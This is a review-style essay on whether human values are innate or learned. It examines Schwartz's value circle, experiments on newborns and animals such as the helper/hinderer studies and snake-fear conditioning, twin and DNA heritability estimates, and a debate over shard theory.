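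Resistance to changed circumstances is the least likely of the three, even for drives that nobody disputes. In an experiment that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then let some of them eat until they were full. While the lever delivered no food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. Once it delivered food again, the full rats soon stopped pressing. They had only ever eaten this food while hungry, so they had to taste it while full to learn that it was now worth less to them. The value of food to a rat therefore depends on the state of its body, and the rat learns this dependence through experience.

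Human priorities may also depend on living conditions. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that people in less developed countries distinguished less sharply between achievement, wealth and power. They suggest that where life is precarious, people need to pursue their own interests and have less reason to distinguish finely between ways of doing so. The pattern could also mean that the questionnaire works less well in those countries.

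### What universality can and cannot show

Even a value found in every society examined might be learned, because people everywhere face similar problems. They all get hungry and ill, spend years depending on adults, and have to live with others who can help or hurt them. Schwartz traces the values in his theory to the needs of the body, the demands of dealing with other people and the requirements of group life. Natural selection could have given everyone the same values in response to these demands, but each generation could equally work them out for itself.

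The circle is especially weak evidence for innateness, although it is the best-supported part of Schwartz's theory. Seeking excitement usually means giving up some security, regardless of why a person wants either. Even if people had learned all their values, they would still find that some goals go together and others conflict. The shape of the circle may therefore come from the way the world limits action.

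Even the high rank of benevolence might be explained by how people like to describe themselves. Schwartz and Cieciuch gave respondents six possible answers, four for degrees of similarity and only two for degrees of dissimilarity, because people tend to think it desirable to hold values. Every society has reasons to praise members who are kind to those around them, so a person may claim to be kind because they have learned that kindness is praised.

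Universality is still evidence, though not proof, that a value is innate, as Carruthers holds. It is stronger evidence when people share the value even though their relevant experience differs greatly from place to place. A value that is not universal may also be innate, because an innate response can depend on conditions that only some societies provide.

Specific norms vary. Some communities expect women to cover their hair, and others attach no meaning to whether they do. Observant Jews and Muslims don't eat pork, and many Hindus don't eat beef. A killer may go to prison in one legal system, face execution in another, and owe compensation to the victim's family in a third. Atari and colleagues cite a 1980s study that found that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Most people in Western countries would see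 nothing wrong with either.

Nobody thinks the Brahmin rule is innate, and children have to learn it from other people. Moral foundations theorists respond that such rules are local expressions of a few shared intuitions, in this case about purity and the pollution of death. This may be right, but with six foundations to choose from, a theorist can fit almost any rule to one of them after hearing about it. For purity to explain anything, it has to predict which rules societies will and will not have. It might predict that taboos about corpses, food, sex and bodily waste are far more common than taboos about pebbles or the colour of the sky, and that the difference is larger than we would expect if people were only learning to avoid disease.

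### From "benevolence" to "distress at isolation"

Schwartz defines benevolence as preserving and enhancing the welfare of people one often has contact with. It is a poor target for anyone looking for mechanisms in the brain, even though it ranks near the top almost everywhere. A man may drive his neighbour to hospital because he is fond of her, because he would feel guilty otherwise, because his religion requires it, or because he expects her to return the favour. Any of these motives could lead him to say that he resembles someone who cares for others. We can't tell from his score which motive he has, and the motives may well depend on different mechanisms.

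Another difficulty is that the survey factors behind such categories need not correspond to any single process within a person. A factor is a group of questions whose answers vary together between people, which is also why researchers can give the same scales to twins. People who run fast also tend to jump far, so a statistician could extract a factor called "athleticism", but no single organ produces it. If everyone cared equally about their children, answers to questions about it would not vary, and no factor would appear. The method therefore cannot detect values that everyone holds equally, which are the kind a nativist would most like to find.

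Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour circle, in which each shade blends into the next. He says that researchers can divide the circle of values into as few as two parts or as many as 19, depending on their purpose, and he does not claim that the parts are natural units. The comparison suggests how his circle could be accurate and still be a bad guide to mechanism. Human colour vision depends mainly on three types of light-sensitive cell, and nobody could have found them by dividing the colour circle more finely. Similarly, a few drives combined with a lot of learning might produce all 19 values without resembling any of them.

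"Distress at isolation" is a better unit because it names a situation, a reaction and something that should end the reaction. A young animal that loses contact with its companions becomes distressed and calls, then calms down when they return. Researchers can arrange each of these events and measure what follows. Panksepp noticed that the misery of broken relationships resembles withdrawal from opioid drugs, and guessed that the brain's own opioids might be involved in social attachment. He and his colleagues gave low doses of morphine to isolated puppies, and the puppies cried less. His laboratory later mapped places in the guinea pig brain where electrical stimulation produced distress calls.

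The morphine may have relieved the puppies' loneliness, or it may just have made them drowsy or comfortable. An experimenter can check by measuring how much the same dose reduces their other activity and their response to pain. No comparable experiment exists for benevolence, because nobody has said what event would trigger it.

Several other candidates are specific enough by this standard. Hunger and pain clearly are, and so is the rough play of young mammals. Panksepp once had 16 graduate students watch two young rats play for half an hour, after telling them that one had lost its cortex soon after birth. Most of them mistook the intact rat for the one without a cortex. Small lesions in one part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, had a much larger effect: rats pinned each other 73 per cent less often. Play therefore has a recognizable form and depends more on some parts of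 the brain than on others. A mother's care for her newborn young is a similar case.

Purity, tradition, autonomy and the fulfilment of talents are not specific enough, though some may contain parts that are. Purity might include disgust at the smell of rotting meat, and autonomy might include an infant's struggle against being held down. A researcher could look for either, but finding one would explain only part of the value it belongs to. Much of the rest would involve ideas that a person has to learn, such as chastity or free choice.

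Distress at isolation has the same limitation. It could explain why a woman wants her friend's company, but not why she minds that the friend has a kidney stone. A nativist needs a separate candidate to explain that, such as an unpleasant reaction to signs of pain in someone familiar. A reaction can also be specific and still be learned. A child old enough to get lost in a crowd has had years to learn that food, warmth and comfort come from its parents, so its panic at losing sight of them could be learned even if, as Davis and Montag remark, nobody has to teach the child to panic.

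## Testing whether a preference is unlearned

Some reactions, such as a lost child's panic, could have been learned. Experimenters have found three ways to identify unlearned ones. They can test babies who have had almost no time to learn, raise animals without the experience that might teach a preference, or show that animals learn some things much more readily than others.

### Testing newborns

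In 1975 Carolyn Goren and two colleagues tested 40 babies whose median age was nine minutes. They moved a head-shaped board past each baby's eyes and measured how far the baby turned to follow it. The babies followed a board with a face drawn on it further than one with the same features in the wrong places. Later studies found that newborns look longer at faces than at scrambled faces. *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and adds that newborns prefer eyes that look straight at them to eyes that look away.

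A nine-minute-old baby has hardly had time to learn what a face looks like, so something about the preference is probably unlearned. But it may not be a preference for faces as such. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia and two colleagues reported that newborns favour any pattern with more in its top half than in its bottom half. A baby with this bias would end up looking at faces, because few other things near it have that arrangement. A positive result at birth therefore shows that something in the display attracts babies without teaching, but finding out what takes further experiments.

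Even a newborn has had some opportunity to learn. In 1986 Anthony DeCasper and Melanie Spence reported an experiment in which women read the same story aloud every day for the last six weeks of pregnancy. After birth, their babies adjusted how they sucked on a dummy to hear that story instead of a new one, a preference they must have learned in the womb. Fetuses also learn flavours, so early preferences for voices, rhythms or foods are weak evidence of an unlearned preference unless the experimenter knows what reached the womb. Preferences for visual patterns are better evidence, since a fetus sees very little.

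Newborns' responses to crying are harder to interpret. Geraci and colleagues cite studies in which newborns became more distressed at another newborn's cry than at a recording of their own. This seems to count against Heyes's view that babies come to associate the sound of crying with their own distress, because a baby's own cry is the one it has heard most often while distressed. But people hear their own voices partly through the bones of the skull, so the recording may not have sounded familiar.

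Failing to find a preference at birth shows much less than finding one. The baby may see too poorly or tire too quickly to reveal a preference, or the trait may mature later. Carruthers mostly leaves late traits out of his case for innateness because it is hard to separate maturation from learning. He mentions evidence that a girl's age at her first period is related to whether her father lives at home. Menstruation is not learned, so an effect of upbringing on a late trait does not show that the trait is learned.

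Premature babies offer a partial solution, because they have had more experience of the world than full-term babies of the same age since conception. Both groups start smiling at people at roughly the same age since conception, so premature babies start later after birth. If smiling depended only on the amount of experience since birth, both groups would start equally long after birth. The extra weeks of looking at faces do not seem to make premature babies smile sooner. A similar comparison could help with any preference that appears in the first few months, but a few weeks' difference at birth would be too small to help with one that appears at four years.

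### Withholding the experience

Researchers can test traits that appear late in an animal's development by withholding the relevant experience for as long as necessary. Yoichi Sugita raised infant monkeys for six to 24 months without letting them see any face, human or monkey. In 2008 he reported that they still looked longer at photographs of faces than at photographs of other objects. This suggests that monkeys do not need previous experience of faces to prefer them.

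Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues got a different result in 2017. Their monkeys also grew up without seeing faces, but they preferred to look at hands, and looked at faces no more than at other things. They also did not develop the patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces in ordinary monkeys, although they developed patches for other categories. The two teams raised and tested their animals differently, which may explain the conflict. Perhaps an inherited bias draws a young monkey's eyes towards faces, but the monkey must see real faces to keep that preference as an adult.

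If an animal still shows a preference after deprivation, the experiment rules out only the missing experience as the source of that preference, as Lehrman pointed out. If the preference disappears, the animal may normally learn it, but the deprivation may also have damaged something the preference depends on. Kittens that spend their early weeks with one eye covered lose much of the use of that eye, but no one takes this as evidence that kittens are taught to see. The result from Livingstone's laboratory is more informative than a general failure of vision would have been, because the monkeys saw normally and took an interest in hands.

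Geraci and colleagues describe two experiments closer to social values, both with female chicks that had no relevant visual experience. In one, the chicks preferred to approach a display of two moving chickens facing each other rather than two facing away. In the other, they seemed to avoid an aggressor more than its victim. Chicks are convenient to test because they can walk soon after hatching, but their social lives are very different from those of humans.

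Researchers may not deprive a child of experience to test whether a preference is unlearned. They can only study children who have missed some experience through illness or misfortune, and such children usually differ from others in several ways at once. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt filmed children born deaf and blind and found that they smiled and laughed, though they cannot have copied these expressions from anyone's face. But they had felt other people's touch and comfort all their lives, so their smiles are little evidence as to whether affection for other people is unlearned.

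### Learning some things more easily than others

A preference can also be learned through a system that is ready to learn it. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling let thirsty rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a flash and a click with every lick. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a drug, and shocked the feet of others. When they later tested the taste separately from the flash and click, the rats that had been ill avoided only the taste, and the shocked rats avoided only the flash and click.

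If rats associated a bad event with whatever came before it, both groups should have learned about both signals. The taste was clearly noticeable, since the ill rats learned to avoid it, and so were the flash and click. Garcia's group also found that rats could connect a taste with illness that began an hour or more later, whereas animals usually learn to fear a sound only if the shock follows within seconds or minutes.

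Adult rats might have learned from past meals that food can cause stomach trouble, so in 1982 Gregory Gemberling and Michael Domjan tested one-day-old rats. The pups learned to avoid a taste after illness and a texture after shock, but not the reverse. The tendency to associate food with illness thus seems largely unlearned. The aversion to a particular food is still learned. Garcia's rats came to avoid a sweet taste, which rats normally like.

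*Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (Cook and Mineka, 1989) applied the same reasoning to fear. Wild rhesus monkeys are usually afraid of snakes. Most laboratory-raised monkeys are not, but they quickly become afraid if they see another monkey panic at a snake. A naturalist who found the fear in every wild monkey might therefore call it innate even if each generation had learned it from the last. In the laboratory, one monkey that had learned her fear by watching another later served as a model from which others learned.

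To find out whether monkeys would learn to fear anything in this way, Cook and Mineka edited videotapes of frightened monkeys so that the same monkey, making the same movements, seemed to be reacting to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions. Before and after, the experimenters put the snake or flowers in a clear box and a treat on a ledge behind it, so that the monkey had to reach over the object to get the food. A frightened monkey leaves the food alone. The monkeys acquired a fear of the toy snakes but not of the flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys acquired a fear of a toy crocodile but not of a toy rabbit, so the first result was probably not just because monkeys learn to fear animals more readily than plants.

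In an earlier experiment, monkeys had learned about as quickly when flowers on the screen signalled a reward as when snakes did, which is evidence against the flowers being too dull to learn about. Oddly, in that earlier work, two of the thirteen monkeys that watched a model panic at flowers and stay calm near snakes showed signs of becoming afraid of snakes. Cook and Mineka suspected that the complicated tape had confused the animals, which is partly why they made simpler ones. According to In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears*, monkeys that had learned the fear by observation were no less afraid three months later.

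These experiments show that monkeys inherit a readiness to learn to fear snakes, and they count against an innate fear that needs no learning. If the monkeys had learned to fear flowers just as quickly, a general ability to learn from others' fear could have explained the results. To test concern for others in this way, a researcher would have to encourage children equally strongly to care about a companion's comfort and about something arbitrary, such as whether the companion wears a hat, and compare how quickly they came to care about each. The researcher would also have to account for what the children had already learned, whereas Cook and Mineka could control their monkeys' earlier learning far better.

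### Fear of snakes, or attention to them

In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001), Arne Öhman and Mineka later proposed that humans have an evolved fear module. This system is centred on the amygdala, responds automatically to dangers from the evolutionary past, and is hard to control consciously. Some of their evidence came from experiments in which people received shocks while looking at pictures. After the shocks stopped, people's skin kept reacting to pictures of snakes for longer than to pictures of flowers, though some laboratories failed to repeat this. Adults have also heard that snakes are dangerous, so such experiments cannot isolate the inherited part of the fear.

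Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache suggested that people instead inherit a tendency to notice snakes quickly, which makes the fear easy to learn. In 2008 they showed that young children, like adults, find a snake among pictures of flowers faster than a flower among pictures of snakes. In later experiments, babies looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than a happy one, but did not act afraid. A baby that notices snakes quickly and notices how adults sound around snakes will soon learn to fear them, even if nothing in its brain treats snakes as bad beforehand.

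Measurements from babies' brains are compatible with this view. *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain* reports larger electrical responses to snakes than to frogs or caterpillars in babies of seven to ten months, and interprets them as increased attention. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* complicates this view by reporting wider pupils in infants who saw spiders and snakes, since wide pupils indicate arousal and not just attention. But pupils also widen with interest and pleasure, so their width can't distinguish fear from fascination, and neither can the brain responses.

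The evidence is weaker for spiders than for snakes. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* describes an experiment in which people concentrated on another task while an unexpected picture appeared. Fifty-three per cent noticed, located and identified a spider, compared with 10 per cent for a housefly. But in another experiment people found snakes faster than spiders when the search was difficult, and the overall results for spiders are mixed.

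The distinction between attention and fear also applies to moral values. Unlike an innate drive, a bias in attention affects only what the individual notices and therefore learns about. If babies look longer at kindness than at cruelty, they may value kindness, or they may just find it more interesting.

### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported the best-known test of a moral preference in infants. Babies watched a wooden shape with large eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape, the helper, pushed the climber up from below, and sometimes a third, the hinderer, pushed it down from above. After the babies had seen this repeatedly, an experimenter held out the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

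Babies also preferred a helper to a neutral character, and a neutral character to a hinderer, so they seemed both to like helpers and to dislike hinderers. According to HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*, the researchers took their findings to support the view that this capacity is "universal and unlearned". That conclusion went well beyond the experiment, which neither measured nor controlled the babies' earlier experience. Six-month-olds have had ample time to learn, from being fed, lifted and comforted, that those who help are good to be near.

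Damian Scarf and colleagues doubted that the babies were judging anyone's conduct. The climber bounced when it reached the top, and they thought babies might simply have liked the character they associated with the bouncing. When they changed which character the bouncing was paired with, the babies' choices changed to match. In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), they argue that such associations could also explain the preferences in Hamlin's other puppet shows. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that Scarf's climber had not kept its eyes on the top of the hill, so the babies may not have understood what it wanted. When she fixed the climber's gaze on its goal, babies chose the helper even without the bouncing.

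Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference at all. In a related study by Hamlin and Wynn, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that had helped another to open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) tried twice to replicate this result in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*. In their first attempt, which followed the published method as closely as possible, 62.5 per cent chose the helper. In the second, which used advice from Hamlin's group, 50 per cent did. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

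*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, much larger repeat of the hill study by ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 babies, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The babies watched a standard video instead of a live show and then chose between the two characters. Some saw a control version in which the character pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill.

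About 49 per cent of the babies who saw the social version chose the helper. In the control version, about 56 per cent chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split, and the researchers found no preference at any age. They concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies had suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

Michael Frank, one of the researchers involved, warns in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) against concluding that the 2007 result was false. The sample was large enough to detect a preference much smaller than the original one, but all the babies saw versions of a single video, which some people have suggested moved too fast for them to follow. Frank also points to a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found the preference fairly often, though not in every laboratory. The preference may therefore be real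 even though the video failed to bring it out, but Frank admits that this is not much comfort, since a group of experts designed the video for that purpose. If they don't know how to produce the preference reliably, a nativist can't yet use it as evidence.

Hamlin helped to lead the replication, and Frank praises her for seeing it through when it called some of her work into question. She discussed the failure to replicate on *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, along with her recent difficulty replicating classic findings in the laboratory, though not online. She has since tested much younger babies.

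### Helping and hindering at five days old

Geraci, Hamlin and their colleagues tested 90 newborns in a hospital in Catania, at an average age of five days. Each baby saw two looping animations side by side for up to two minutes, while a camera recorded where it looked. The characters were plain grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one ball approached another in one animation and backed away from it in the other. Babies looked at the approach for an average of 44.5 seconds and at the avoidance for 25.1 seconds.

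The second experiment used a simplified version of the hill. The babies looked at helping for 45.6 seconds and at hindering for 30.1. When the climbing ball was an inert object that never moved by itself, they looked slightly longer at the downward push, though not reliably. A third experiment repeated the helping and hindering displays with new babies, who looked for 45.2 and 28.2 seconds respectively. In each of the three experiments, 14 of the 18 babies who saw the social displays looked longer at the friendlier one.

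It's hard to see how these babies could have learned the difference. A fetus cannot watch one ball push another, and five-day-olds have seen people approach both to cuddle them and to prick their heels for blood tests. The control displays also make a simple preference for upward movement unlikely. But each group had only 18 babies, all from one hospital, and the researchers could not repeat the control condition in the third experiment because Geraci was moving to another university. In the second experiment, the preference for helping appeared only in the first of two trials, though in the third experiment it did not depend on the trial. Another team needs to repeat the work before anyone relies heavily on it.

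Even if the result holds, the babies may have been responding to how the helper moved rather than to its helping. A helper usually moves in the same direction as the character it helps, while a hinderer moves against it. Elizabeth Spelke argues in *What babies know* that babies may prefer characters who imitate others, without understanding that anyone has been helped. Geraci and colleagues accept that their displays cannot separate the two explanations. Adults who were shown the animations described the balls as friendly or aggressive, but this shows only that people who already know what helping is can see it in the displays. Future displays could include a helper that has to move away from the climber to help it, for example to remove an obstacle, though newborns might not be able to follow such a complicated story.

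The newborn study and ManyBabies 4 do not strictly contradict each other. The newborn study measured looking at five days old, while ManyBabies 4 measured reaching at around eight months, and a bias of attention at birth does not necessarily lead a baby to choose a particular toy later. Some early biases also fade. For example, babies follow moving faces with their eyes less readily in their second month than at birth. But a nativist who relies on this explanation gives up the claim that made the 2007 study famous, that babies prefer those who help. The nativist can then claim only a tendency to look at certain kinds of movement, which may or may not develop into a preference for helpers.

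*Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises the possibility that babies may treat helping as evidence about a relationship instead of about someone's character. In one pair of experiments, infants saw one character help another push a boulder up a hill and a third character get in the way. They later looked longer when the hinderer helped the same individual than when the original helper did, which suggests that they were surprised. When the individual in need was someone new, they looked equally long whichever character helped. The infants seem to have expected the helper to favour a particular companion rather than to be kind in general. Babies need to tell which adults will look after them, so knowing who cares about whom would be useful, but a baby could know this without yet caring about anyone else's welfare.

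## What twin and genetic studies can and cannot show

Experiments on babies tell us little about values that people express only later, such as respect for authority or concern for strangers. Researchers have mostly studied those values by comparing twins. If identical twins have more similar views on authority than fraternal twins do, genes probably influence those views. Researchers use the comparison to estimate *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with their genetic differences.

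### How to calculate heritability from twins

Identical twins have practically the same genes. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The standard method assumes that both kinds of twin share their upbringing to the same degree, and it divides the variation in a trait into three parts that add up to 1. A is the part that goes with genes, C the part that goes with the environment the twins share, and E is everything else, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C, so their correlations should be:

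r identical = A + C

r fraternal = ½A + C

Subtracting the fraternal correlation from the identical one leaves ½A. Heritability is therefore A = 2(r identical − r fraternal).

Suppose that scores for respect for tradition correlate at 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins. Then A = 2(0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, C = 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Genetic differences are associated with 40 per cent of the variation in scores, shared upbringing with 5 per cent, and other experiences and measurement error with 55 per cent. These percentages describe differences between people, so they do not mean that 40 per cent of any one person's respect for tradition comes from their genes.

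Because the formula doubles the gap between the correlations, it also doubles any error in the gap. If identical twins persuade each other to agree and this raises their correlation by 0.05, the heritability estimate rises by 0.10. *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026) found an effect of this kind among 44,500 pairs of American twins. Some firms pay the same worker more than others do, and the heritability of this premium was first estimated at 0.21. But 11.4 per cent of same-sex twin pairs worked for the same firm, about twice the rate for other same-sex siblings. Excluding pairs who had worked together reduced the estimate to 0.07, which could not be distinguished from zero. Twins who discuss politics may similarly influence each other's opinions.

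People's tendency to choose partners like themselves can bias the estimate in the other direction. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a pooled analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. When people with similar genes for a trait have children together, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. If they shared 55 per cent, the correlations of 0.45 and 0.25 would give a heritability of 0.20 ÷ 0.45 = 0.44, and shared upbringing would explain almost none of the variation.

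### Estimates for values, morals and politics

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviews all the published twin studies of personal values and groups them by the main divisions of Schwartz's circle. In most of the studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritabilities ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent, which is too wide a range to put much weight on any single study. An average is more useful, and Card and colleagues cite an average heritability of 31 per cent across 35 twin studies of social values.

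Shared upbringing usually accounts for less. *All in the genes dba All in the family* (2017) reproduces the summary of a study of 399 pairs of twins aged seven to 11 and their parents. The children's priorities resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes, but most of the variation in priorities was associated with influences that family members did not share.

Twin studies have given conflicting results on whether moral foundations are heritable. Zakharin and Bates (2022) ran two studies with 2,020 participants in total and found that moral concerns were heritable. Kevin Smith and colleagues had earlier found no heritability in Australian twins, but Haidt objected that their first questionnaire was too short to measure the foundations at all. A later reanalysis, using methods deliberately chosen to inflate the heritability estimate, still gave only 0.12 to 0.14 for a 10-question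 version and 0.23 to 0.24 for a 20-question version, and models without any genetic influence fitted the answers equally well. Better questionnaires evidently raise the estimate, though perhaps not by enough to settle whether the foundations are heritable. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports higher figures from a different moral scale, with a heritability of 58 per cent for the belief that one should promote everyone's well-being impartially and 42 per cent for willingness to harm some people for a greater good.

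Researchers have studied political attitudes more thoroughly. Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, analysed answers from Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71, including 708 complete pairs. They measured right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for tradition and obedience) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups to rank above others). They also asked about trust and altruism.

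| Trait | Genes (A) | Shared environment (C) | Everything else (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Social dominance | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Trust | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Altruism | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

These figures are less precise than they look. The plausible range for the heritability of altruism was 0.11 to 0.46, and answers to the five questions used to measure it, about acts such as giving blood or pushing a stranger's car out of the snow, were only weakly correlated. Inconsistent answers inflate the share attributed to individual experience in the last column. When Kandler and colleagues corrected for them in a German sample, individual experience accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation in authoritarianism and 37 per cent in social dominance.

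Authoritarianism is also an exception to the rule that shared upbringing matters little. Decades after leaving home, the Norwegian twins still resembled each other more than their genes would predict, although people's tendency to marry others like themselves could explain some of this.

### Estimates from DNA

Geneticists can now look for the relevant genes directly with genome-wide association studies, which test whether each of a very large number of common genetic variants is correlated with a trait across many people. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026) pools such data from 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Common variants explained 4.8 to 9.3 per cent of the variation in each trait, and 9.3 to 13.3 per cent with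 questionnaires of typical reliability. Studies of twins and adopted children had given a figure of about 50 per cent, according to Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*.

Heritability estimates from DNA are generally lower than those from twin studies, a gap known as *missing heritability*. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, from the geneticist Sasha Gusev's newsletter, reports a heritability for height of 45 per cent from DNA and 70 to 80 per cent from twins. For behavioural problems, the estimates are 6 per cent from DNA and 58 per cent from twins.

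Part of the gap arises because these studies mostly miss rare variants. Gusev thinks twin studies also exaggerate heritability. He gives the example of an imaginary peanut allergy that develops only in children who both have a certain gene variant and grow up in a home without peanuts. Identical twins share the variant and the home, so their correlation is 1. Fraternal twins share the home but often not the variant, so their correlation is about 0.5. The formula gives 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, a heritability of 100 per cent, although feeding the children peanuts would prevent every case. Among unrelated people, many carriers of the variant ate peanuts early and have no allergy, so the variant predicts the allergy much less well.

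*Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* prints Gusev's example and also raises objections to it. If such combinations were common, adoption studies should give much lower heritability estimates than twin studies, because adopted children grow up in different homes from their biological parents. The estimates from adoption studies are not much lower.

DNA evidence about values themselves is scarce. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) combined many genetic variants into a score that predicts neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. The score's association with people's values rose and fell in a wave around Schwartz's circle. This suggests that some genes affect both temperament and priorities, but it does not show how heritable any value is. Genes almost certainly make some difference to most values that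 vary between people, but it is still uncertain whether they account for closer to a tenth of the variation or closer to half.

### Miller's case against shard theory

In 2022 Geoffrey Miller argued that findings like these refute shard theory, which holds that people develop their values by learning, starting from crude inherited reward circuitry. He took the theory to imply that everyone inherits much the same few rewards, so differences in values must come from family, culture and other experience. He countered with a pooled analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, mostly behavioural, in which heritability averaged 0.49 and family environment typically had a negligible effect.

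Miller also argued that if genes set up a reward system before birth and experience does the rest, genetic influence should shrink as experience accumulates. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and helpful behaviour becomes more heritable between the ages of two and seven. Other heritable traits, such as sexual jealousy and styles of parenting, do not appear until much later. He added that genetic differences affect the wiring of the whole cortex, which seemed to him to contradict the claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

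Quintin Pope replied that he had expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values, given how hard it would be for them to locate a learned concept in the brain. It makes no strong prediction about how much genes influence values, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. It also doesn't require everyone to have the same reward circuitry. Pope thought breeders could domesticate foxes only because the foxes already differed genetically in what they found rewarding.

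Pope also answered the argument from age. An artificial agent that learns from rewards behaves at random at first, whatever its reward function, and the reward function shapes its behaviour more and more as training goes on.

Byrnes, who finds twin studies convincing, gave a human version of the same answer. He imagined Alice, whose inherited reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her. She is not an authoritarian child, because she has a sheltered upbringing and never hears an argument for those ideas. By adulthood she has met many people and read many things, so she is much more likely to have come across the ideas and liked them. An identical twin would tend to arrive at similar views. Heritability would then rise with age because people gradually learn which ways of life suit their innate rewards. Byrnes admitted that he did not know what kind of reward function could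 favour authoritarianism.

As for the cortex, Byrnes's notion of learning from scratch already allows for inherited wiring, so genetic differences in wiring do not refute him.

His explanation of the rise in genetic influence with age is plausible, but the rise is less general than was assumed in the exchange. Earlier studies found little genetic influence on adolescents' conservatism and much more after the age of 21. Kandler and colleagues therefore predicted that genetic influence on authoritarianism and social dominance would increase across German twins aged about 15, 21 and 27, but it did not change reliably. For authoritarianism, the influence of the environment that only twins share did grow, perhaps because adult twins talk to each other about politics. The researchers compared different people at each age and used only four questions per attitude, so they could have missed a modest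 rise in genetic influence.

Another result fits Byrnes's account less well. PsyPost describes a twin study in which genes affected people's initial political views but not how those views later changed. If people's views were still changing to suit their innate rewards, genes should have predicted the direction of change. Byrnes could answer that these people had already settled on views that suited them before the study began, but showing this would require following twins from childhood.

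### Differences between people and the origin of a value

Miller's argument would still have a deeper problem even if every estimate were exact. Heritability concerns differences between people, but the dispute about innate values is mostly about how anyone comes to have a value at all.

Suppose every human inherited exactly the same dislike of being burnt. People would still give slightly different answers on a questionnaire, because of their mood or a misread question, but those differences would not be linked to genetic differences. The heritability of the dislike would be close to zero, although it was completely innate. Concern for others may be a little like this. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) reports that scores for care clustered near the top of the scale in Britain and the United States. When nearly everyone gives nearly the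 highest answer, twin studies have little variation to analyse, whatever the reason people care.

A skill that everyone has to learn can have a high heritability. Suppose that inherited differences in hearing and patience add 4 units to the variation in how well children play the piano, and differences in their lessons add another 4. Heritability is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. If all the children then get almost identical lessons, so that lessons add only 1 unit, heritability rises to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, but the children still have to be taught to play. *The First Law of Behavior Genetics* mentions a real case, mobile phone use, which is heritable even though phones are far too recent for anyone to have evolved a desire for them.

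Genes can also affect a value indirectly. Petrova (2026), in *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left*, reports that people with a higher genetic likelihood of doing well on cognitive tests tended to favour left-wing economic policies if they grew up poor and right-wing ones if they grew up wealthy. The same variants were associated with opposite politics, so they are very unlikely to encode a preference for either side. They may instead help people work out which policies would benefit those they grew up with.

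The small effect of shared upbringing is also easy to over-interpret. The C in the formula covers only differences between homes within the sample. Anything that all the Norwegian twins were taught about fairness or obedience made no difference between them, so it is missing from the estimates. A culture could instil a value in everyone, and a twin study within that culture would attribute none of it to the environment. In *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure*, Fuentes and Bird (2022) conclude that heritability does not measure the contribution of nature relative to nurture.

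Miller's evidence counts against one kind of learning theory, in which everyone starts with identical drives and parents instil the rest. Anyone who holds that view has to explain why identical twins are so much more alike than fraternal ones. The evidence does not refute shard theory as Pope defends it, since people may inherit different reward functions and ways of learning and still acquire all their particular values from experience. However, this defence makes the theory compatible with almost any heritability, so a finding of 0.3 or 0.5 does not support it.

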